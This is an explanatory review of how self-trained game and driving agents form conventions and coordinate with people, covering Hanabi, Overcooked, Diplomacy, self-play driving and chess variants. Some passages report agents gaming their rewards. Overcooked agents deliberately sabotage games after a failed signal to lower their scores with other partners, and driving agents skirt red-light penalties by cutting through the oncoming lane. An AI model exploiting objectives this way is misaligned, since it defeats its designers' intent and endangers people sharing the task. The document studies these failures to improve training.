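In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score, with a maximum of 25. They build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 up to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero.

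Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Naming both the colour and the rank of every useful card would take far more, so good teams have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a player points out a single red card early on, the partner may conclude that it can be played, since the player would have little other reason to mention it.

Self-play agents also learn hidden meanings for hints, but these differ between runs. Bard and colleagues trained many copies of one learning program separately. One resulting agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could be discarded, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. A hint meant to get a card played could therefore make an unfamiliar partner discard one. The ten best agents each scored at least 20 with a copy of themselves but did far worse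 with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any other partner. The scoring makes these failures look more extreme, because three mistakes reduce a team's score to zero even if it has played many cards correctly.

The game allows many such disagreements. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that there are 120 ways to rearrange the five colours without changing the game. If each colour stands for a different instruction, two agents that assign the instructions at random have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing on all five.

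Rainbow, a simpler program, learned almost the same strategy in every training run. It usually hinted a rank to tell its partner to play the newest card. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because Rainbow could remember only the last action, which ruled out many conventions. So the number of conventions an agent might learn depends on its memory and training method as well as on the game.

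Experienced people also rely heavily on unstated meanings. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this by calculating how likely each played card was to fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If a card could be any of eight remaining cards and three of them would be playable, its predicted failure rate is 5/8. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one. In 425 games between people, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. The safest card according to the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time. These players came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

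The most efficient conventions can be hard for people to use. One hand-written Hanabi program, HatBot, numbers every possible instruction and adds up the numbers for all the other players. If the right instruction is number 3 for Anna and number 2 for Ben, the program gives a hint that stands for 5. Anna can see Ben's cards, so she knows his number is 2 and works out that hers is 3. Ben does the same with Anna's cards, so both get their instructions from one hint. A program called WTFWThat, which uses a related code, averages 24.83 points in four-player games, compared with 21.78 for FireFlower, which follows human-style conventions. Bard and colleagues think people could learn HatBot's code, though they would not find it intuitive. HatBot and WTFWThat did not learn by self-play, but their scores show that a code that looks nothing like ordinary human play can do well in Hanabi.

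### Self-trained cooks with human partners

Conventions also matter in games where players can see everything. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients into pots, wait for the soup to cook, fetch dishes and serve the soup. Both see the whole kitchen, but they have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that self-play agents do badly with people in this game, and later studies confirmed it. In tests for *PopGen* (2026), a self-play agent played with a partner that put ingredients into the pots but never started the cooking. The agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never started a pot or served any soup. It had apparently learned one half of a routine and could not do the other half.

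Such failures may not happen mainly because agents and people follow different conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the play of 25 people with eight conventions that agents had learned. Twenty of them played most like the convention that ordinary self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent did badly with these people, who complained that it blocked their way or stood around doing nothing. Nobody followed any one convention perfectly, and a self-play agent gets little practice in the situations that arise when a partner departs from the routine.

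### Remedies that use no human data

Researchers have tried to make self-trained agents better partners by removing arbitrary choices from training or by having the agents practise with more varied partners.

Other-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, removes choices that depend only on labels. It trains a strategy π to maximise

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

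Here J is the team's score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue for one of the partners. Suppose two partners each press one of ten buttons and score only if they press the same one. Nine of the buttons give one point for a match, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play scores highest by settling on one of the nine, but two separately trained agents will then match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. In other-play, the partner's labels for the nine keep changing, so the agent learns to press the tenth button, which scores 0.9 both in training and with any other agent trained this way. If all ten buttons are identical, other-play still cannot produce a match more than one time in ten on average.

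In Hanabi, other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did, but designers must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these relabellings is computationally hard, and offer a method that does not need them. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the program instead learns which changes preserve the score. Even a full list of relabellings would not settle every choice, because a rule about a partner's newest card and a rule about the oldest may work equally well, and no change of colours turns one into the other.

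Fictitious co-play trains an agent with varied partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked from different random starting points. They saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 saved versions, which stayed fixed. These partners followed different conventions because they came from different runs, and the early versions played clumsily.

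In a study with 114 people, fictitious co-play agents delivered more soup with human partners than self-play agents did, and people preferred playing with them. They also did better than agents trained with a model of human play, although that model was built from only a few recorded games per kitchen. In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

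Strouse and colleagues also trained a version with only the 32 finished agents and no clumsy partners. With a simulated human, it made 4.7 deliveries per game, compared with 10.6 for the full method. Practice with 32 conventions was not enough, because the agent also had to learn what to do when its partner made mistakes or stood still.

Separate runs may still produce similar partners. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained each new partner π to be different from the earlier ones by maximising

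J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · M

The first term is the new partner's score with its copy. The second subtracts its score with π*, the earlier partner it works with best, and α and β set the weights. The last term, M, is the score from games that begin with a mixture of both kinds of partner and switch to a copy at a random moment. Without M, agents found a way to cheat. An agent might start a game by putting a plate in an odd place as a signal. A copy would pick it up, but any other partner would leave it there, and the agent would then deliberately ruin the game to lower its score with that partner. With M, an agent that sabotages games after a failed signal risks ruining its own score.

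An agent trained on the resulting set of partners averaged 3.68 with the 25 people, compared with 2.08 for the self-play agent. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. The agent's advantage over the expert is only just statistically significant, and all of these figures come from one kitchen layout.

Newer methods vary more in training than the partners' conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes training an agent with a range of imperfect partners. The agent collided less often with people, who also rated the teamwork as smoother. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents that practised in varied kitchens with varied partners did better than agents trained with earlier methods, including when they played with people.

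Varied practice can't teach an agent about goals that none of its partners had. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had tried to maximise the game's score, and none had a favourite ingredient.

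The older methods also do badly in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game that includes kitchens where partners have to work out a convention during play. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across six kitchens, self-play agents averaged 171 with their copies and −17 with agents from other runs (wrong deliveries lose points). Other-play and fictitious co-play raised the average with agents from other runs only to about 15.

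### Agreement between programs and agreement with people

Because tests with people are expensive, researchers often check only whether separately trained agents can work together. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) notes that they also increasingly use programs that imitate people as stand-ins. In Hanabi, these tests give very different answers. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a published set of human conventions:

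| Method | With a copy | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

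The second method rewards the agent for keeping its choices random during training, which discourages it from giving one colour a special meaning. This almost completely eliminates incompatibility between runs. The agents all learn the same way to play, but it differs from how people play, and they do slightly worse than ordinary self-play agents when paired with the bots trained on human games.

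Off-belief learning makes an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed strategy had chosen them. At the first level, that strategy is random, so a hint carries only its literal meaning. Each later level assumes that the partner played at the level below. This gives separate runs a common starting point, and the resulting agents play well with bots trained on human games. Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, close to the 26.2 points for people. The gap shows that players use hidden meanings, but not whether they use the same ones. Level-4 agents scored just 5.2 with Will-Hanabi, which represents a different group of human players than the bots trained on human games, so compatibility with people depends on which people the agent plays with.

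In the last two methods, language models wrote the playing programs as code. A model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with a copy of itself and improve it, without contact with other partners. In Overcooked V2, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 179 with a copy and 170 with programs the same model had written in separate sessions. Astra could not name any of the six kitchens when asked, so it probably hadn't memorised solutions. These results don't show that agents can learn to be compatible without human data, because language models learn from human text, which may give separate programs the kind of shared background that makes people say "heads". In Hanabi, the written human conventions also helped directly, raising the score of Fable's code with Will-Hanabi from 14.9 to 20.3.

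How well the models played with different partners also depended on their instructions. When Chirra and colleagues asked them to maximise the score with a copy of themselves instead of with unfamiliar partners, more capable models scored higher with copies but lost more points when they changed partners. The more capable models were better at finding specialised conventions that only a copy would follow.

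## Human data and models of other players

Language models wrote better partner agents for Hanabi when given written human conventions. Most researchers instead provide recordings of human play. An agent can use these recordings to predict what people will do or to keep its own choices close to theirs. Predicting people well is not enough to make an agent play like them.

### Three meanings of opponent modelling

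"Opponent modelling" can mean three things. An agent may infer hidden facts, such as the ranks of an opponent's pieces in Stratego. It may predict how people act, as Maia does in chess. Or it may assume the other player is a copy of itself, as in plain self-play.

An agent usually has to assume something about how its opponent behaves to infer hidden facts, because a piece's movements reveal its rank only to someone who knows how the opponent moves each kind of piece. When Ataraxos guesses a person's pieces, for example, it in effect assumes that the person moves them as Ataraxos would.

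DeepNash bluffs without a separate model of its opponent, so humanlike tactics don't require one. Training an agent as if the other players were copies of itself does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game but much more in seven-player Diplomacy, as DORA's results showed.

An agent can predict human play well without playing like a human. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 even though its own model of human play rated the move as very unlikely. To make an agent's play humanlike, designers also have to give it an incentive to stay close to what people do.

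### How an anchor works

A human anchor is a network that has learned from recorded games how likely people are to choose each action. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined such an anchor with a search for good moves. Their program looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

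Here Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, and τ(a) is the probability of a under the anchor. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty for departing from human play, and λ sets its strength.

Making action a slightly more likely changes the total at the rate Q(a) − λ · log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ. At the maximum, this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the program could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. Setting the rates equal and solving for π gives

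π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose there are two moves, and people choose the better one, which is worth 1 more, only 10% of the time. The program plays the better move about 15% of the time at λ = 2, 45% of the time at λ = 0.5, and almost always at λ = 0.1. The program therefore imitates people when λ is large and mostly picks the best move when λ is small. At any λ, it never plays a move that the anchor gives zero probability.

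Ataraxos adjusts its probabilities during search with a formula of the same form, but it uses its own self-trained network as the anchor in place of τ. The formula itself doesn't make play humanlike, so any resemblance to human play has to come from the data used to train the anchor.

With several players, Q(a) depends on what the others do, so the program works in rounds. In each round, it draws an action for every player, updates each action's average reward against the others' choices, and recalculates every player's probabilities. This method is called piKL.

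Monte Carlo tree search already favours moves to which its network assigns a high probability, so chess and Go programs don't need a new method. The constant c sets the strength of this bias. Jacob and colleagues ran the search with networks that had learned from human games. With 50 simulations per move, search raised a Maia network's rate of matching moves by chess players rated 1900 to 1999 from 53.2% to 54.3%, and another network's rate of matching professional Go players' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. When the researchers weakened the bias too far, both rates fell below those of the networks alone.

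These gains are small, but the programs also became much stronger. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search and still predicted people's moves better. This is probably because good players look ahead, which a network that only imitates their moves does poorly. The gain in chess was larger for strong players than for weak ones, which fits this explanation.

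### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used an anchor to train Diplodocus, a successor to DORA that plays Diplomacy without messages. In self-play, the KL penalty applied to all seven players, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout training.

People differ in how carefully they play, so Diplodocus draws λ for each player at random from several values. In real games, these range from 0.0001 to 0.1, on a scale where winning is worth 1. For its own orders, Diplodocus uses λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and humanlike.

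At 0.0001, the human data has almost no pull on Diplodocus's own orders, so it must affect its play mainly in two other ways. It shapes Diplodocus's predictions of what the other players will do, and it shaped the training games from which one of the agent's networks learned which orders to consider.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, called High and Low, in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. High trained with λ at 0.01 or 0.1, and Low with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1. They also entered DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to score as highly as possible against six imitations of people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was, and the organisers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

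| Agent | Other players in its training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies held less close to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies without human data | 13% | 32 |

Seven equal players would average 14.3%. Each agent played 50 games, which leaves a standard error of three or four percentage points. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that human data helps, but it doesn't show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger. In games among programs, Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, clearly more than BRBot's 18%. However, five of the other eight programs in that pool chose their orders with the same anchored method, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

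The reviews by three Diplomacy experts separate the agents better. Each expert studied seven games by each agent without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the most humanlike, and one described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". All three also chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like as an ally.

The same expert considered both BRBot and DORA very unlike people. BRBot kept offering support to everybody, including players who were better placed to attack it, so nobody could tell from its offers whom it wanted as an ally. It had trained against fixed imitations of people, which couldn't learn to distrust it. DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and seemed not to expect revenge. A copy of DORA would have no reason to take revenge unless it benefited from it, but people often take revenge even when they gain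 nothing.

BRBot is the most useful comparison for judging which model makes play humanlike. It trained with a model of how people act and scored well in games with them, but it didn't play like them. Diplodocus trained in games where every player, including itself, had a reason to stay close to human play. The comparison is imperfect because Diplodocus's training opponents also made fewer blunders than BRBot's.

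The experts agreed less about strength. Two considered Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, while the third called it very weak. Each had seen different games, so the agent may have played well in some and badly in others.

An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during training. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA that started by imitating people but was not penalized for departing from human play. As training went on, it became worse at predicting people's orders, while Diplodocus-High improved its results and stayed accurate. Jacob and colleagues tested two finished agents of the older type. DORA's most likely order for a unit matched the human one 29.1% of the time, and an agent that had started from human games reached only 37.8%.

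*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) similarly separates predicting people from responding to them in Hanabi. It first imitates players of different skill by using a range of λ values, then trains a partner to play with them. The partner has its own penalty for departing from human play, because without it the partner might drift away from human conventions.

### Cicero and the use of language

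In the standard game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages between turns. Language is a convention with a vast number of alternatives. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents trained from scratch with free-form messages would almost certainly not arrive at English. They might coordinate perfectly in a code that no person could read.

Meta's program Cicero learned to write from people. According to Meta AI, its dialogue model began as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, and then learned from more than 40,000 games played by people. A model that only imitates messages may produce ones that don't match the program's moves, so Meta's researchers automatically labelled the messages in the training data with the moves the players were planning, called intents.

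During play, Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, then chooses a plan for itself and its possible partners. The plan becomes the intent, and the dialogue model writes a message to fit it. For example, if the plan needs another player's support, the message might propose that support.

Cicero has to infer what other players intend, even though they may be lying. The anchored formula helps by combining what people usually do in a situation with what they stand to gain. Suppose an ally has promised to support an attack, and a network trained on human games and messages estimates a 90% chance that the ally will do so. If betrayal is worth 1 more to the ally than keeping the promise, the formula at λ = 0.5 raises the estimated chance of betrayal from 10% to 45%.

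Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous human players in an online league between August and October 2022. It sent an average of 130 messages per game. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) ranks it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's result is strong on the compatibility test, since a player can hardly do well in Diplomacy without persuading people to cooperate. It doesn't show how much of the success came from the messages and how much from the planning. It also can't show that negotiation leads self-trained agents to humanlike play, because Cicero's language and many of its habits came from people.

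### Self-trained drivers

Driving also depends on conventions. Drivers have their own destinations, but all want to avoid a crash, and they rely on each other to keep to the expected side and yield when expected. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Designers can write human conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using GIGAFLOW, a traffic simulator built at Apple. Their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in self-play, or about 9,500 years, without any human data. They were rewarded for reaching their goals and for staying centred in and aligned with the lane, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

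The simulator gave each agent different weights for these rewards. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against traffic. No agent could see another's weights or destination, so each had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers. The varied partners in fictitious co-play serve much the same purpose in Overcooked.

The resulting agent learned to take turns when lanes merged, clear traffic jams and turn round when an accident blocked the road. It beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, only five of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame on the agent. But the other cars in these tests followed simple rules or recorded paths, so the results don't show how the agent would drive among people who react to it.

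Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and call the approach labour-intensive. Each term is simple, but together they encode much of the traffic code. For example, the agent doesn't have to work out which side of the road to use, because the map gives each lane a direction and the reward favours following it. This probably explains why the same agent could handle both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

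A later attempt to reproduce the approach shows what happens to conventions that the reward leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, with a model about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. They then tested whether the agents obeyed several traffic rules:

- **Turning lanes.** Cars that started in the wrong lane for a turn moved to the right one in 127 of 128 scenes.
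- **Yielding at a stop line.** In 63 scenes, a car on a side road with a stop line met a car on the main road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scene.
- **Pedestrian crossings.** Cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, they usually drove across behind the person instead of stopping.
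- **Red lights.** Some cars drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line itself.

Using the correct turning lane has a practical advantage, since turning from the wrong lane cuts across other traffic. Who yields at a junction is closer to a pure convention, because either car can go first as long as the other waits. The self-trained cars coordinated by some rule that ignored the stop line, but a person driving on the main road would expect the car at the line to wait.

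More rewards could fix some of these faults. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded properly at a stop line, so they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers. Recordings of people driving can include conventions that designers recognise but can't write as a formula.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving data an agent needs. They first trained an anchor model on recordings that the self-driving car company Waymo made while people drove its cars. They then ran self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a penalty for departing from the anchor. In the test, the agent drove one car in recorded scenes while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

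| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring agents to between 30 minutes and 3 hours of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, and more data brought no further improvement. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2.0% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for agents without the anchor. But the anchored agents left the road about twice as often, so the share of fully successful trips hardly changed.

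The anchor changed how the agents drove more than how often they succeeded. An average trip took 3.8 seconds without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. Agents without it drove very fast, cut through narrow gaps and swerved round other cars, while anchored agents kept larger distances and gave way at junctions.

Much of the haste came from a training setting that reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay. Reaching the goal after 38 steps is then worth 68% of the full reward, and reaching it after 64 steps is worth only 53%. People want to arrive on time but seldom as early as possible. This difference from human play therefore comes from how the designers valued time, and an anchor is only one way to correct it.

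The KL penalty in this study runs in the opposite direction to the one in the formula for π. Jacob and colleagues penalise an agent for taking actions that people rarely take. Cornelisse and colleagues penalise it for neglecting actions that people often take:

λ · Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a))

In the two-move example with λ = 0.1, the usual human move has a probability of less than 0.1% under the first penalty and about 9% under the reversed one. The reversed penalty always leaves some probability on actions that people take, but it can also allow actions that people never take. Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice of direction critical in their own games. Tree search in chess and Go effectively uses the reversed penalty.

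The human-driven cars in the main test were recordings, so they could not react to the agent. A recorded car may drive into the agent from behind if the agent is slower than the person who originally drove there, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. The test shows whether an agent fits in with what people did, but not whether people could predict it or adapt to it.

Another test used 200 difficult scenes with simulated drivers that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. At-fault collisions fell from 3.8% without human data to 2.8% with 30 minutes of it, but were 3.6% with 3 hours. In the same scenes with recorded traffic, they fell from 4.9% without human data to 2.6% with 30 minutes and 2.8% with 3 hours. Some of the benefit of human data in the main test may therefore arise because the other cars could not get out of the way.

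The thirty-minute figure also includes only the driving that the anchor copied. The self-play games took their maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each. With only ten such scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions was 14% even with the anchor, so the method needs more than half an hour of recordings. The comparison with agents that had no anchor is still fair, because they used the same scenes.

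A separate measure compares the statistics of simulated driving, such as speeds and distances, with those of real traffic. The score rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving. GIGAFLOW's agent scored 0.62, though the two teams may not have used exactly the same scoring method. SMART, a model trained to imitate traffic using the full Waymo data, scored highest at 0.755 but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, so its closer match to human traffic did not make it a safer driver.

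### Whether an anchor limits strength

An anchor can reduce an agent's reward. Always choosing the best action would incur a penalty of λ · log(1 / τ(best)). The anchored policy does at least as well when penalties are subtracted from reward, so it loses at most that much reward in a single decision. If people choose the best move 10% of the time and λ is 0.1, the limit is 0.23. The actual loss in the example with two moves is far smaller, about 0.0004. The limit assumes that the agent's estimates of reward are right and that the other players don't change their behaviour.

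Those assumptions often fail, and anchoring an agent to human play can then make it stronger. AlphaStar's rating, for example, rose when training penalized it for departing from human play. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that a weak anchor (λ = 0.001) improved an agent's average score by about 5% over search without an anchor. Its opponents were six agents that imitated people, so it also gained from expecting humanlike play.

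An anchored agent can also become far better than the people or programs it learned from. The 30-minute driving anchor alone reached the goal safely in 37% of scenes, compared with 97% after self-play. The penalty did not force the agent to repeat the anchor's mistakes, because the rewards for avoiding them were larger than the penalty.

Researchers in self-driving disagree about whether to keep self-trained agents close to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) does so using a large model of human traffic, and warns that agents which only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that training against recorded human driving ties agents to what people did and keeps self-play from exploring other behaviour. The two papers have different goals. An agent that has to share the road with people benefits from being predictable, even if a faster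 driving style would work among copies of itself.

The objection is stronger in games like Go, where surprising an opponent does no harm. Suppose people would play a move like AlphaGo's move 37 one time in ten thousand, and that it is 0.05 better than a move they play half the time, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At λ = 0.1, the anchored program would choose the rare move only about once for every 3,000 times it chose the common one. With a weaker anchor, at λ = 0.005, it would choose the rare move more than four times as often as the common one. A strong anchor would make a Go program easier to predict, but it would also remove many of the unusual moves that professionals later learned from.

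## Rules and worlds designed by people

Even an agent that trains without human data learns a game that people made. People abandon games that seem to be pure luck or that they can't get better at, and they adjust the rules of others. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) recounts that medieval chess had a weaker queen and bishop and no castling, the move that puts the king behind a rook for safety. The modern game dates from the fifteenth century.

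This history suggests that people selected games they could learn to play well. If the best strategies in a game were far beyond human understanding, practice would bring players little reward, and few would keep playing. Researchers then train agents on the games that survived. When AlphaZero rediscovers popular openings, the reason may be that people kept a game whose good openings they could find. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence of how agents would behave on problems that nobody chose for being learnable. If this argument is right, self-trained agents should look less human in games and worlds that people have not selected.

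### Games of skill

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues describe the surviving games as games of skill, which share two features. Players who practise improve and start to beat less experienced players, and at any level there are several styles, each good against some and bad against others. Rock-paper-scissors lacks the first feature, so hardly anybody plays it to measure skill.

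In a game of skill, styles of play vary most at middling strength and less towards the top. They also vary less towards the bottom, since few strategies lose to everything, so a drawing of the strategies is shaped like a spinning top. The wide middle contains strategies that no sensible person would use. For example, two Go programs could use their early moves to signal a number to each other, after which the one with the "losing" number deliberately loses. A designer can choose which number loses to which so that such programs form a circle, with each beating the next. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that tic-tac-toe allows a circle of 47 strategies and Go allows one of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

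To measure the shape of a game, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs of varying strength and computed an equilibrium among them. They grouped the programs used in that equilibrium into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest until none were left. The size of a cluster shows how many styles counter one another at that level of strength. In nine games that people play, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and small among the strongest programs. In Blotto, a game from economics textbooks in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength, because stronger play requires mixing more strategies at random. The researchers point out that people would find such mixing hard.

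When the top is narrow, style no longer decides who wins among the best players, but their styles can still differ. An agent and a person who both get near the top therefore need not play alike. Kuhn poker has timid and aggressive equilibrium strategies that earn exactly the same, so players can differ visibly without either gaining from it. Even on the 3×3 Go board, some variety remained among the strongest programs.

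The measurements are also limited because most of the programs were search programs that differed in search depth and in their random choices. Deeper search makes such programs agree more often on the best move, which could by itself reduce the variety of play among the strongest programs. Hard-to-learn randomness does not always drive players away, since good poker depends on it too.

### Chess with one rule changed

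Chess with an altered rule is a more direct test because people have had little chance to select the new game. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine sets of rules, each slightly different from ordinary chess. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world champion from 2000 to 2007, then studied the games AlphaZero played against itself.

The changes had very different effects. The table gives the value of two pieces in pawns, estimated from how well the pieces left on the board predicted the winner of AlphaZero's games. It also shows how far the openings moved away from those of ordinary chess:

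| Rules | Knight | Rook | Change in openings | Kramnik's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 5.63 | | |
| No castling | 2.97 | 5.02 | 13.2 | New openings, familiar later play |
| Pawns move only one square | 2.95 | 5.36 | 20.3 | Slower and more strategic |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 2.25 | 3.58 | 11.9 | New ideas at every stage |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 2.99 | 24.2 | "Alien" |

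The change in openings is the average of

log p(s) − log q(s)

over openings s of ten moves by each side. Here p(s) is the probability of the opening under the network that produced it, and q(s) is its probability under the other network. A value of 13.2 over twenty moves means that the second network considers each move about half as likely as the first does. The comparison between rows is rough. When a rule removes moves, the openings come from the altered game, and when it adds moves, they come from ordinary chess.

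Without castling, most known openings no longer work. Under ordinary rules, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik had used against Kasparov in 2000, when chess programs still rated it as better for White. White's main reply in that opening is to castle, so that line is impossible without castling. But Kramnik found that the general principles of bringing out the pieces and protecting the king still applied, and that late middlegames and endgames looked the same.

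He called the variant in which pawns can move sideways the most perplexing of all, and even after studying AlphaZero's games, he was not sure what each side should aim for. In ordinary chess, a pawn that no other pawn can defend may remain a target for the rest of the game, and players build long plans around it. When pawns can move sideways, such weaknesses are never permanent. AlphaZero moved a pawn sideways on 11.4% of all moves and often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns.

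Restricting pawns to one square changed the openings almost as much as letting them move sideways, yet Kramnik did not find the one-square game alien. So a person can recognise the ideas in a game even when its moves are hard to predict from experience. The concept of a lasting weakness still applies when pawns move more slowly, but not when they can move sideways. Neither set of rules was part of mainstream play, so the difference can't be due to people having selected one set and not the other.

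Kramnik's opinion is limited evidence because he is only one player, he had publicly promoted chess without castling, and he was comparing a lifetime of ordinary chess with a short study of the variants. People who grew up with sideways pawns might have names for the patterns that puzzled him. Players do adapt to new rules, but not immediately. At a tournament without castling in Chennai in January 2020, one player developed a knight to its usual square, whereas AlphaZero would have kept room for a pawn to shelter the king. In another fast game without castling, Kramnik opened by pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, an idea AlphaZero also favours. To tell whether the rules are bad or just unfamiliar, researchers would need people to play chess with sideways pawns for years and then judge AlphaZero's games again.

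### Familiar objects and loopholes

Designers of video games rely on what players already know, for example that ladders are for climbing. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by changing the graphics of a game so that players could no longer use it. With some changes, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of 2. The knowledge that helped most was very general, such as expecting objects to matter and things that look alike to behave alike.

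The changes slowed a learning agent far less, because an agent that starts with random weights has no such expectations. The winning moves also stayed the same. A person who would see an agent climbing a ladder to avoid an enemy in the original version might see only meaningless movements among coloured patches in the disguised one. Whether people recognise a plan can therefore depend on how the world is drawn as well as on what the agent does.

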